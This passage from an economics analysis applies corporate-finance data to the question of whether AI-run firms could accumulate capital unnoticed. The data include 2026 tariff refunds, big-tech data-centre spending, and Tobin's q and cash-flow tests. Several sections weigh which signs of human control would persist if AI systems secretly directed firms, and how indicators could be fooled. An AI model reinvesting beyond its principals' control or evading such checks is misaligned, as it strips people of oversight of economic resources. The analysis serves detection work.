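Statisticians usually want a signal to be about twice the typical error before they accept it as real, or $576 billion here. Starting from $1 billion, the AI-run group would reach that after 59 years at a 15% return, 17 years at 50% and 9 years at 100%. This is about seven years longer than it would take to match the discrepancy alone at 15%, and less than three years longer at the two faster rates.

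Even with more accurate data, a forecast based on recent years could mistake the saving of AI-run firms for ordinary saving. If these firms were already growing in those years, their saving is part of the trend, and the forecast will treat it as normal. The forecaster would have to use a period before such firms existed, but the older the period, the less useful it is for predicting how companies save today. An ordinary technology boom would also push saving above a forecast based on older data.

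### The tariff refunds of 2026

In early 2026 a court ruling, rather than any change in company behavior, caused a jump in the US accounts much larger than any current AI-run firm could cause. In February the Supreme Court ruled that certain tariffs the government had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were unlawful, which obliged the federal government to repay importers and other businesses about $166 billion plus interest.

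BEA classified the refunds as a capital transfer from the government because they came from a legal dispute and were unrelated to what companies produced or imported that quarter. It recorded all $166 billion ($664 billion at an annual rate) in the first quarter of 2026, when the obligation took effect, regardless of when the Treasury would pay. Capital transfers don't count as profit, so the refunds did not change corporate profits, private saving or GDP. They raised the government's net borrowing and businesses' net lending. BEA treats interest on the refunds separately, as income that businesses earned while the government held their money.

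Nonfinancial corporations' share of the refunds was $565.9 billion at an annual rate. Because their internal funds include capital transfers, the refunds raised those funds sharply, and the financing gap fell to −$634.9 billion. The last column of the following table excludes the refunds.

| Nonfinancial corporations, $ billion at annual rates | 2025, fourth quarter | 2026, first quarter | 2026, first quarter, without refunds |
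|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving, after capital transfers | 3,361.8 | 3,978.7 | 3,412.8 |
| Less: profits kept abroad | −95.6 | −144.3 | −144.3 |
| **Internal funds held at home** | **3,266.2** | **3,834.4** | **3,268.5** |
| Capital spending | 3,101.8 | 3,199.5 | 3,199.5 |
| **Financing gap** | **−164.4** | **−634.9** | **−69.0** |

Without the refunds, companies' internal funds hardly changed, while their capital spending rose by almost $98 billion. They therefore had less to spare than in the previous quarter, although the published gap makes it look as if they had far more. Subtracting the full $664 billion would overcorrect, because some of it went to other recipients. The result would be a positive gap of about $29 billion, as though companies' spending had exceeded their funds.

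A search that used internal funds would have raised a false alarm more than two and a half times the size of the 2025 discrepancy, but one that used net saving would have found nothing unusual. Net saving rose only from $681.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $692.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, because BEA had kept the refunds out of profit. If BEA had counted them as ordinary income, nonfinancial corporations' net saving would have nearly doubled, before any tax on the refunds.

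Tariff refunds appeared in the accounts before companies received the cash. At the end of March, the Fed's figures included a $141.5 billion claim on the government among nonfinancial corporations' financial assets, although the corporations could not yet spend it. The Treasury made the first payments, of nearly $22 billion, in May (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Refunds $22 Billion in Tariffs, Canceling Out Customs Revenue*). By the end of June, the claim had fallen to $56.4 billion. Refunds to all businesses had reached $100 billion by August (Rogelberg, 2026, *Damage from the chaotic tariff regime cannot be refunded*). A later section uses investment and payout figures to examine what companies did with the money.

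An earlier one-off instead lowered companies' internal funds in the last quarter of 2017, though their business was no worse than before. A new tax law charged companies a one-time tax on the profits they had built up abroad. According to a Commerce Department note published by the news service MNI, statisticians recorded it as a capital transfer of $250 billion from business to the federal government, or $1 trillion at an annual rate.

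## The AI data-centre boom in corporate cash flow and sector balances

The companies that build AI data centres resemble self-expanding capital because they put most of what they earn into machines that earn more. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's tally of company reports. That three-month total slightly exceeds the error in the Federal Reserve's accounts (its "discrepancy") for all nonfinancial corporations in 2025. Human executives run these four companies, so an indicator that flags them as AI-controlled accumulation has given a false alarm.

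### What the four companies spent

| | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Change in a year | Plan for 2026, $ billion | Free cash flow in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | about 220 | Negative |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | about 170 | Positive |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 | −$2.1 billion |
| **Total** | **210.2** | **+84%** | **720–740** | |

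These figures match company results, except for Amazon's, which depends on what counts as spending. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call, gives $75.9 billion, which would lower the total to $207.4 billion. Microsoft's figure also includes finance leases, while Meta counts only the principal it repays on them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). These differences are too small to affect the argument.

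In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by July they planned to spend $720–745 billion. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, by Fitzgerald's figures, so the 2026 total would be nearly three times as large. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). A wider forecast from S&P Global puts spending on technology infrastructure at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

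Free cash flow has fallen just as fast. Amazon's was $38.2 billion in 2024 and $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, although its operating cash flow was 29% higher than a year before. Meta's free cash flow went from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to slightly below zero a year later. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209.1 billion the year before.

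### Where the money came from

Most of the money for the AI data-centre boom still comes from the companies' own customers. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, about 80% of what it spent on property and equipment. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, 82% of its $51.4 billion in capital spending, which left a shortfall of $9.1 billion. Alphabet raised far more than that from outsiders, issuing $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, and bought back no shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

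Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% even though its operating income rose 30%, mostly because changes in working capital absorbed $17.4 billion. Some of that went into inventory, which has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025 as Alphabet has begun selling its own AI chips as complete systems. The national accounts treat a rise in inventory as investment, so this part of the shortfall would not reduce Alphabet's saving. An $8.7 billion capital loss on its shareholdings would not reduce it either.

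In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), described a shift from cash flow to debt in *Financing the AI boom*. They found that the big AI builders had historically carried much less debt than other US firms because their profits covered their investment. They expected these firms to turn to bonds, leases and loans, and thought selling new shares would be slow and expensive. Alphabet has since sold $12.4 billion of shares.

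The fastest-growing source in the study is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Outstanding private loans to AI-related firms rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from under 1% to nearly 8% of all private credit. The average loan was $169 million, against $90 million in other sectors, but the terms were similar. AI-related borrowers paid a margin of 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, against 6.1 for others, and loans in both groups ran for a little under five years. The study counts any company that the data provider PitchBook files under AI, big data or cloud technology as AI-related, so the $200 billion is not a measure of the four giants' debt.

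Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that private credit to AI firms could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They scale up today's loans in line with forecasts that annual US data-centre investment would rise by $100–225 billion over five years. Amazon's planned increase for 2026 alone is $92 billion, though that covers all its spending worldwide. If the forecasts were too low, the credit estimate probably is too.

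The second study, BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published in March, covers borrowing on and off the balance sheet. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities above five years. The cost of insuring their debt against default rose, especially for those with weaker credit ratings. They also keep some borrowing in separate companies, which BIS calls "shadow borrowing":

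1. A group of investors sets up a new company and puts in some of the money. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The new company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds, and builds the data centre.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and may guarantee some of the debt.
4. The rent pays the lenders.

Meta uses an arrangement of this kind in Louisiana and Texas. It has agreed to put up 20% ($8.2 billion) of an expected $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. In the statistics, the other $32.8 billion of construction belongs to someone else. If the new company is a partnership, the Federal Reserve counts it as noncorporate business, and the spending does not appear in the corporate table. Once Meta starts paying, the rent on an operating lease would lower its saving,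 as rented computing does.

According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. Together these exceed its total assets of $1,003 billion. A commitment becomes investment or a current cost only when the goods or services arrive, so the 2026 accounts show little of the growth that Alphabet has already agreed to.

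### The same years in the national accounts

Someone looking only at these four companies would expect the corporate sector to be short of money, and so to have a positive financing gap. The figures below are from the Federal Reserve's June 2026 release, which predates the September revision to the years from 2024 onward. The last column is at an annual rate and excludes the tariff refunds.

| Nonfinancial corporations, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first quarter |
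|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving, after capital transfers | 2,893.4 | 2,951.2 | 3,184.2 | 3,412.8 |
| Capital spending | 2,851.4 | 2,956.1 | 3,075.7 | 3,199.5 |
| Net dividends | 1,385.6 | 1,539.6 | 1,401.0 | 1,550.6 |
| Shares bought back, less new shares sold | 611.0 | 398.0 | 304.1 | −124.4 |
| New bonds, other debt securities and loans, less repayments | 238.1 | 445.4 | 552.0 | 1,249.3 |
| **Financing gap** | **7.7** | **97.7** | **−131.2** | **−69.0** |

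The gap was positive in 2024 but became a surplus of $131.2 billion in 2025, the opposite of the change expected as the data-centre boom gathered pace. Yet companies borrowed more every year. By early 2026 they were taking on new debt at more than five times the 2023 rate and selling more shares than they bought back.

Free cash flow is measured before payments to shareholders, while the internal funds in the financing gap are measured after dividends. In 2025, companies as a whole therefore paid for all their capital spending and $1.4 trillion of dividends without outside money. Net buybacks, which the gap leaves out, were $304.1 billion, more than twice the surplus left after capital spending and dividends. Companies can also borrow to lend to customers or buy foreign businesses, neither of which counts as capital spending in the gap.

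The change from 2024 to 2025 breaks down like this:

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Profit before tax, after tax write-offs | −136.0 |
| Tax write-offs, added back | +410.1 |
| Lower tax payments | +3.2 |
| Lower dividends | +138.6 |
| Inventory adjustment and capital transfers | −67.5 |
| **Internal funds held at home** | **+348.5** |
| **Capital spending** | **+119.6** |
| **Financing gap** | **−228.9** |

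(The items differ from the total by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Companies kept more partly because they paid out less. Dividends fell 9% in 2025 while saving and investment rose, which matches the pattern for AI-controlled accumulation in the earlier comparison of explanations. An analyst watching those three series would have had reason to worry. Dividends then recovered to an annual rate of $1,550.6 billion in early 2026, higher than in 2024, without anyone having to take control back from an AI. The rise in borrowing was better evidence against AI control, because a group of firms that funds all its own growth doesn't need to borrow.

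### How the sector covers its spending while its biggest spenders borrow

A sector total combines companies that have spare cash with companies that need it. If one company has $100 million and spends $150 million, while another has $300 million and spends $230 million, the first must borrow $50 million, but the two together have $20 million left over, so their combined financing gap is −$20 million.

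Much of the US result seems to come from other companies holding back their capital spending. Going by Fitzgerald's totals, the four companies spent roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $530 billion, or some $280 billion more than in 2024. Capital spending by all nonfinancial corporations rose by $243 billion over the same period. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the four companies' total includes construction abroad and land purchases. But if three-quarters of their spending was in the United States, it would account for almost nine-tenths of the sector's increase, and other companies' spending would hardly have grown in dollar terms.

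The boom also partly funds itself, because what some companies spend on data centres is revenue for others. Suppose a chip company sells servers for $60 billion that cost it $20 billion in wages and imported parts. The buyer borrows the full price and expects the servers to last six years. This example ignores tax, dividends and any income from the servers.

| First year, $ billion | Chip seller | Buyer | Together |
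|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| Depreciation, added back | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Gross saving | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Capital spending | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Net lending | 40 | −60 | −20 |

The buyer borrows $60 billion, but the two companies together need only $20 billion from anyone else. The seller might buy the buyer's bonds. The seller books its profit at once while the buyer spreads the cost over six years, so total profit rises by $30 billion in the first year. If orders then stop, the seller's profit disappears and the buyer's depreciation reduces total profit by $10 billion a year for five more years. As long as orders keep growing, companies book profits before the costs that will later reduce them. The effect would be weaker with a foreign seller, since its profit would go to another country's corporate sector.

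Alphabet's accounts show how large the lag is on the buyer's side. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter and charged $8.4 billion of depreciation. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it depreciates over six years. The rest goes on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. If the whole $51.4 billion were split in those proportions, it would add only $1.5–2 billion to depreciation in each later quarter.

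Tax law widens the gap between cash and profit. Alphabet (2025) noted in its third-quarter results that the tax law of July 4, 2025 let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and depreciate eligible equipment faster, and that its operating cash flow already reflected this. If the buyer in the example could deduct all $60 billion at once instead of $10 billion a year, a 21% tax rate would save it $12.6 billion in the first year instead of $2.1 billion. It would pay back the extra $10.5 billion over the next five years, when it had none of the purchase left to deduct.

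In the Federal Reserve's table, write-offs rose by $410.1 billion in 2025, compared with $31.9 billion in 2024. Companies gained only the tax saving from this increase, because larger write-offs lower pre-tax profit in one line and the Fed adds them back in another. Even if the new law caused the whole increase, the saving at 21% would be about $86 billion, or a quarter of the rise in internal funds. The larger write-offs also made profits look weaker. Pre-tax profit in the table fell by $136.0 billion in 2025, while profit before write-offs rose by $274.1 billion.

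Profits have since grown much faster. BEA's measure for all US corporations rose by a combined $590 billion, at an annual rate, in the second and third quarters of 2026. The economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, and BEA attributes the acceleration mainly to investment and government spending. The rise in profits and investment would be consistent with chip sellers and builders booking profits on the boom while buyers' depreciation lags, but BEA's release doesn't break down the profit increase by industry, and imports also rose.

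The profits that companies announce are a worse guide because they can include gains on investments, which BEA leaves out. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, but this included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In the third quarter, without a gain on that scale, Amazon's net income was $20.7 billion.

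### Signs that people are directing the boom

The companies had to persuade bond buyers, private credit funds and new shareholders to give them money, and any of these could have refused. But outside money pays for a fairly small part of the spending. Amazon could have paid for four-fifths of what it bought over the past year without it. Microsoft didn't need outside investors' approval, and it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The St. Louis Fed expects companies to depend more on outside money as AI investment grows, because their cash, at about 5.5% of assets, won't be enough.

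Shareholders also react to the plans. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, 2026, the day after it reported negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. Press estimates of the loss in market value during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). The shares had also dipped in July after the company raised its spending forecast (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, 2026). Amazon lost 7% in after-hours trading.

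These reactions are hard to interpret because each company announced several things. Alphabet had also reported weaker growth than analysts expected, and Amazon had given a cautious sales forecast. Meta's shares rose more than 5% after hours even though its spending was up 80% and its free cash flow had turned negative. Microsoft's rose more than 2% after it spent $45.2 billion, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026) in *微软，业绩全面超预期*. Investors seem willing to accept the spending if they expect it to pay off.

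So far the falls have not changed the companies' plans. Alphabet kept its forecast for 2026 and said spending would rise significantly in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Of the four companies, only Microsoft lowered its forecast in October, by $5 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Other shareholders in Alphabet and Meta have little power to insist on a change, because founders with special voting shares control both companies.

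The companies also have large orders from customers. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $578 billion in signed orders, 鲍 reports, and its revenue grew 39.3% in a year. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% to $677 billion, and revenue from its Azure cloud service rose 48%. These figures suggest that the companies are building to meet demand, since an unprofitable firm expanding for its own sake would have trouble winning such contracts.

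Some of the demand comes from other companies in the AI boom, though. Amazon's list of new cloud agreements includes Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle, all of which sell AI services, computing or chips. It also includes NATO, the telephone company Verizon and a university hospital in New York. Aldasoro and colleagues warn of circular financing among AI companies, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. A backlog of such orders would not prove that anyone else wanted the product.

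### Which signs would survive if AI systems made the decisions

If each company's AI systems drew up the spending plan and its executives approved it without changes, almost nothing in the results above would be different. The companies would still sell bonds, hold earnings calls and publish their backlogs, and a person would still sign the accounts.

Outside finance would continue for as long as the firm needed it. Lenders want interest and collateral, and an AI-run firm with fully used data centres could offer both. If its bonds lasted more than five years, bondholders would have no say in the firm during that time unless it broke the terms. If the centres earn back their cost as quickly as Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, the firm could stop needing new money within a few years of growth slowing. In Scott Alexander's imagined economy, algorithms also run the banks, so even a loan would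 no longer show that a person had agreed to it.

Self-finance isn't evidence of AI control either, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta paid for most of their own growth before the boom. Borrowing does show that someone outside the firm could have refused to fund the next data centre. But refusing a loan only stops new money going in, and doesn't let shareholders take out the money already there.

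Demand would be the easiest sign to reproduce. In Andrew Critch's production web, automated firms buy from one another, so each could truthfully report a growing order book. Backlogs would help only if analysts could trace orders to the final customers and establish how many of them are people or organisations that serve people. Companies disclose a backlog's total and some customers' names, which isn't enough to do this.

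An ordinary boom should also end when investors lose confidence. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms. The AI boom was about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, half the size of the dot-com boom. If spending fell sharply after lenders withdrew, that would be good evidence that outsiders could limit the companies' growth, whoever planned it. It would be much less reassuring if the companies kept spending at the same pace out of their own revenue, although a profitable company with confident human managers would do the same. The test is also slow, because it requires waiting for a credit crunch.

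Share prices would keep responding after AI systems took over the decisions, because shareholders would still care what their shares will pay. Executives can see from a falling price that shareholders are unhappy, but the fall can't force them to change the plan. Shareholders' expectations are still informative, because investors would have little reason to own a firm's shares if they came to believe it would never return money to them, however many data centres it had. The share price would drop well below what the data centres cost to build.

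## Tobin's q and cash flow as tests of excessive reinvestment

Tobin's q is the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If a firm owns data centres that would cost $10 billion to replace, and its shares and debt are together worth $6 billion, its q is 0.6. Another $1 billion of similar data centres would probably add only $0.6 billion to its value, so its shareholders would do better with a $1 billion dividend.

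An analyst could use Tobin's q to look for firms that retain too much capital. Such firms might keep expanding when q is low, or invest more whenever cash flow rises, even if q has not changed. Economists have tried both tests on human-run companies for decades, and have argued for almost as long about what the results mean.

### How q sets the investment rate

An expanding firm pays more than the price of its machines. It also has to install them and train staff, and these costs climb steeply if it hurries. The standard theory assumes that they rise with the square of the gap between the firm's investment rate and its normal rate. Let K be the firm's capital, I its investment this year, a its normal investment rate, and c a number that is larger when haste costs more:

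adjustment cost = (c ÷ 2) × (I/K − a)² × K

The last dollar of investment costs the firm that dollar plus c × (I/K − a) in adjustment costs. In return the firm gets marginal q, which is the amount that one more dollar of capital adds to its value. This counts all the future profit the manager expects from the dollar, after depreciation and with later years discounted. A firm that maximises its value invests until the two are equal:

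1 + c × (I/K − a) = marginal q

Rearranging gives the investment rate:

I/K = a + (marginal q − 1) ÷ c

This is a simplified form of the model in Erickson and Whited (2000), *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, without its random shocks. Suppose the normal rate is 10% and c is 10. The firm invests 10% of its capital when marginal q is 1, 15% when it is 1.5, and 8% when it is 0.8. Some investment at a low q is therefore normal, because stopping abruptly is expensive too, but investment above the normal rate at a low q is the warning sign.

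Only marginal q appears on the right-hand side of the investment equation, so last year's profit or the cash in the bank should affect investment only if it changes what the manager expects new capital to earn.

### Substitutes for marginal q

Marginal q exists only in a manager's expectations, so researchers have mostly used a ratio they can calculate instead, as *Estimating Marginal Q* (2016) notes. That ratio can differ from marginal q for several reasons.

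| Quantity | What it measures | Why it can differ from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal q | The manager's value for one more dollar of capital | |
| Average q | The manager's value for all the firm's capital, divided by its replacement cost | The firm has market power, or its returns change with its size |
| Tobin's q | The financial markets' value for the same capital, divided by its replacement cost | Investors disagree with the manager |
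| Measured q | A researcher's estimate of Tobin's q | Accounts leave out some assets and misstate others |

Hayashi (1982), in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q*, showed that marginal q equals average q when the firm takes market prices as given and doubling its capital and investment exactly doubles its profits and adjustment costs. Abel and Eberly (1994) stress that the investment decision still depends on marginal q, even though only average q is potentially observable.

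A successful AI-run firm might well have market power, in which case its average q can look high even when it wastes money. Suppose a firm's capital cost $100 million, and a product without rivals makes the firm worth $300 million, so its average q is 3. It then builds a $50 million plant that adds only $30 million to its value. Marginal q on the plant is 0.6, so the firm should not have built it, but its average q is still high at 330 ÷ 150, or 2.2. A Boston Fed working paper, *Tobin's q, Economic Rents, and the Optimal Stock of Capital*, adds that when firms earn such extra profits on earlier investments, even marginal q need not equal one at the firm's best size.

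### Innocent reasons for failing the test

Taxes can make it sensible to reinvest at a q below one, as Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, explain. Let θ be the tax rate on dividends and z the rate on capital gains. A dollar of dividends leaves the shareholder with 1 − θ. A dollar that the firm invests raises the value of the shares by q, of which the shareholder keeps q × (1 − z). The shareholder is equally well off either way when

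q = (1 − θ) ÷ (1 − z)

With a dividend tax of 40% and an effective capital gains tax of 10%, the break-even q is 0.67. A firm with a q of 0.7 would benefit its shareholders by retaining earnings instead of paying them out.

To test for the influence of cash flow, researchers add it to the investment equation:

I/K = constant + b × q + g × (cash flow ÷ K)

The investment–cash flow sensitivity, g, is how much more a firm invests for each extra dollar of cash flow at the same q. If g is 0.5, the firm invests 50 cents more. In the simple theory, g is zero. A positive g has two opposite explanations.

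Fazzari and colleagues favour a shortage of money as the explanation for why investment rises with cash flow. Outside investors can't tell good firms from bad ones, so they demand a premium from all of them. A firm will therefore use its own cash first, then borrow, and sell new shares only when q is high enough to cover the premium. A firm with good projects and little cash invests whatever it earns, so its investment rises with its cash flow because it was investing too little. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) applies the same order of financing to the big AI builders, whose spending has outgrown their cash flow.

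The other explanation comes from Michael Jensen's 1986 free-cash-flow argument. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) gives an informal version. Managers want their firm to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge, so they keep money they should pay out and put it into projects that lose value. Debt, boards and the threat of takeover restrain them. On this account, investment rises with cash flow because managers had too much money to begin with.

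Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a firm has funded all its worthwhile projects, whereas the figure in company results also subtracts spending on bad projects. A firm that spends all its spare cash on bad data centres therefore reports no free cash flow, even though it has a great deal in Jensen's sense.

### Firms that kept nearly all their profits

Fazzari and colleagues studied 422 US manufacturers, most of them large and all with growing sales, from 1970 to 1984. They sorted the firms by the share of income each paid out as dividends in at least 10 of the 15 years.

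| Dividends as a share of income | Firms | Average share of income retained | Average q | Investment–cash flow sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 49 | 94% | 3.8 | 0.461 |
| 10–20% | 39 | 83% | 2.4 | 0.363 |
| All others | 334 | 58% | 1.6 | 0.230 |

The 49 low-dividend firms look a lot like self-expanding capital. Their sales grew 13.7% a year after inflation, compared with 4.6% for the firms that paid the most, and they spent nearly all their cash flow on new plant. Twenty of them never paid a dividend during the period.

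Fazzari and colleagues concluded that these firms were short of money. Investors valued them highly, and in years when the firms sold new shares, their q was on average 1.6 higher than in other years, as expected if issuing shares is costly. The sensitivity of their investment to cash flow was 0.670 in 1970–75 and fell steadily as the sample was extended to later years, when investors knew the firms better. Many paid no dividends for the first seven to ten years and small ones after that. Someone studying them in 1975 would have seen firms that kept all their profits, with no sign of when they would stop.

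Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, went back to the same 49 firms and read their annual reports. They judged, for each firm in each year, whether it could have invested more if its managers had wanted to. In 85% of cases it could. Then they ran the cash-flow test again:

| Judgement over 1970–84 | Firms | Investment–cash flow sensitivity |
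|---|---|---|
| Never short of money | 19 | 0.702 |
| Possibly short in some year | 8 | 0.180 |
| Probably or definitely short in some year | 22 | 0.340 |

Investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms with money to spare. Hewlett-Packard told its shareholders in 1982 that paying for growth out of its own earnings had never held it back, yet its investment rose by an estimated $1.15 for each extra dollar of cash flow over the period.

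Kaplan and Zingales also showed that theory does not predict the pattern in the 1988 study. In their one-period model, an extra dollar of a firm's own money raises its investment by

C″ ÷ (C″ − F″)

where C″ is how quickly outside money gets more expensive as the firm raises more of it, and F″, a negative number, is how quickly the returns to investment diminish. The result lies between 0 and 1. But as a firm runs short of cash, both quantities can change, and with some ordinary production functions the sensitivity falls instead of rising.

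Fazzari and colleagues replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that this model missed the point of their method and that the sorting of firms was flawed. A further paper, *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints*, rejected these criticisms. The dispute is about whether firms were short of money, but the Hewlett-Packard case matters for AI-run firms whoever was right. A profitable company that reinvests its earnings as a matter of policy will have a sensitivity near one, and human managers were running such companies in the 1970s. There is little sign that they were wasting the money. Median q was 1.3 in the years when Kaplan and Zingales found that a firm was clearly not short of cash.

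### Errors in q

The sensitivity may also come from measurement error. If measured q is a noisy version of marginal q, the regression gives it too little weight and attributes some of marginal q's effect to cash flow, which tends to be high when marginal q is high.

Erickson and Whited illustrate this with two invented groups of firms. Cash flow has no effect of its own in either group, and the true value of b is 0.04, but noise reduces the estimate to 0.015. In one group, a firm with 0.1 more cash flow per dollar of capital tends to have a q that is 0.5 higher and an investment rate that is 0.02 higher. The true b explains all of the difference in investment (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02), but the noisy estimate explains only 0.0075, so the regression attributes the remaining 0.0125 to cash flow and gives a sensitivity of 0.125. In the other group, the same difference in cash flow goes with a q that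 is 1.5 higher and an investment rate that is 0.06 higher, and the same error produces a sensitivity of 0.375. A researcher would see a large difference in sensitivity between the groups, although the true sensitivity is zero in both.

To remove the noise, Erickson and Whited relied on the lopsided distribution of marginal q across firms, in which a few firms have very high values. Let y be a firm's investment rate and x its measured q, each after subtracting what cash flow predicts. Then

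b = average of (y² × x) ÷ average of (y × x²)

because random errors in x cancel out of both averages. With 737 US manufacturers from 1992 to 1995, the ordinary method gave a sensitivity of 0.392 for firms with a bond rating in all four years and 0.074 for the rest. Three versions of the corrected method gave between −0.041 and 0.105 for the rated firms and between −0.089 and −0.023 for the others, and none of these was reliably different from zero. The share of the variation in investment that the equation explained rose from about 22% to around 40%. Less than half of the variation in measured q reflected marginal q.

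The correction requires the lopsidedness, and Erickson and Whited found no evidence of it when they compared each firm only with its own average. Almeida, Campello and Galvao (2010), in *Measurement Errors in Investment Equations*, report that estimators of this type give unstable results with real data, which contain lasting differences between firms. They prefer instrumental variables, which replace the noisy measure with other variables that predict it. Erickson and Whited (2012), in *Treating Measurement Error in Tobin's q*, reply that every method works if its assumptions hold but can mislead otherwise. They also published an erratum in 2010, which is worth checking before relying on the exact coefficients from 2000. Even perfect data might not settle the matter, because Gomes finds that standard regressions can produce significant cash-flow effects in a model where raising outside money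 costs nothing extra.

Some of the error in q arises because accounting rules treat research as a running cost, so a company's knowledge usually doesn't appear on its balance sheet. In a draft of *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation*, Peters and Taylor (2014) estimated these missing assets by adding up past research spending, less 15% depreciation a year, and a fifth of past selling and administrative costs, less 20% a year. They then subtracted current assets from the firm's market value and divided the result by the sum of its physical and intangible capital. For US listed firms from 1972 to 2010, this measure explained 40% of the variation in total investment, while the usual q explained 28% of the variation in physical investment. Intangibles made up 42% of the average firm's capital. In the published version (2017), they found that investment depends less on cash flow in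 firms and years with more intangible capital. Andrei, Mann and Moyen also find a closer link between investment and q in research-intensive industries.

Counting trained models as capital makes a large difference to an AI company's q. Suppose a company is worth $150 million, owns servers that cost $100 million, and has spent another $100 million on training models. With only the servers in the denominator, its q is 1.5 and it seems to be investing well. With the models included, its q is 0.75, and the company is worth a quarter less than it invested. Renting also makes q too high, because an AI-run firm that rents most of its computing owns so little capital that almost any market value gives it a high q.

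### Cash without new opportunities

A cleaner test is to study a firm that receives money for a reason unrelated to its prospects. The money doesn't change the firm's marginal q, so researchers don't have to measure q, and any extra investment must be caused by the cash.

Blanchard and colleagues searched newspaper indexes from 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits. They kept the eleven that had won cash, in amounts that were large compared with their income, over something that no longer affected their business, such as a discontinued product. One of them, Pennzoil, received $2.3 billion, net of fees and taxes, from the oil company Texaco for breach of an agreement. The median award was $8.9 million, or 22% of the firm's assets.

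These firms had poor prospects. Their median q was 0.52, and four of the eleven had been losing money. The three theories therefore make distinct predictions:

| Theory | What the firm should do with the award |
|---|---|
| Outside money costs no more than a firm's own | Return it to shareholders and lenders |
| Investors can't judge the firm, but managers serve shareholders | Return most of it, perhaps after paying to close failing operations |
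| Managers want the firm to survive under their control | Keep it and spend it |

Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the third theory. It was broadly inconsistent with the first and hard to reconcile with the second. This is better evidence of excessive reinvestment than any of the regressions provide, because it doesn't depend on an accurate q. But it comes from eleven companies, several of them in serious trouble, whose managers may have been fighting to keep their jobs.

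Firms that receive extra cash first pay down debt and build up their bank balances, and raise their investment only later, according to research by Dasgupta, Noe and Wang that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology summarises (HKUST, 2012). An analyst who checked after a year might therefore report that a firm had saved cash it would later spend.

The tariff refunds of 2026 gave money to far more firms than any set of lawsuits. *The Impact of Tariff Refunds on Business Activity* (Fuchs, Penciakova and Robatto, 2026), by economists at the Atlanta Fed, estimates where the $166 billion would go, using shipping records for nearly 175,000 importers sorted by size and credit score.

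| Importers | Share of refunds | Amount, $ billion | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 employees, no credit score | 34% | 56 | Investment, hiring or lower prices |
| Under 250 employees, below-median score | 20% | 33 | Mostly saving, debt repayment or payouts |
| All others | 46% | 77 | Saving, debt repayment or payouts |

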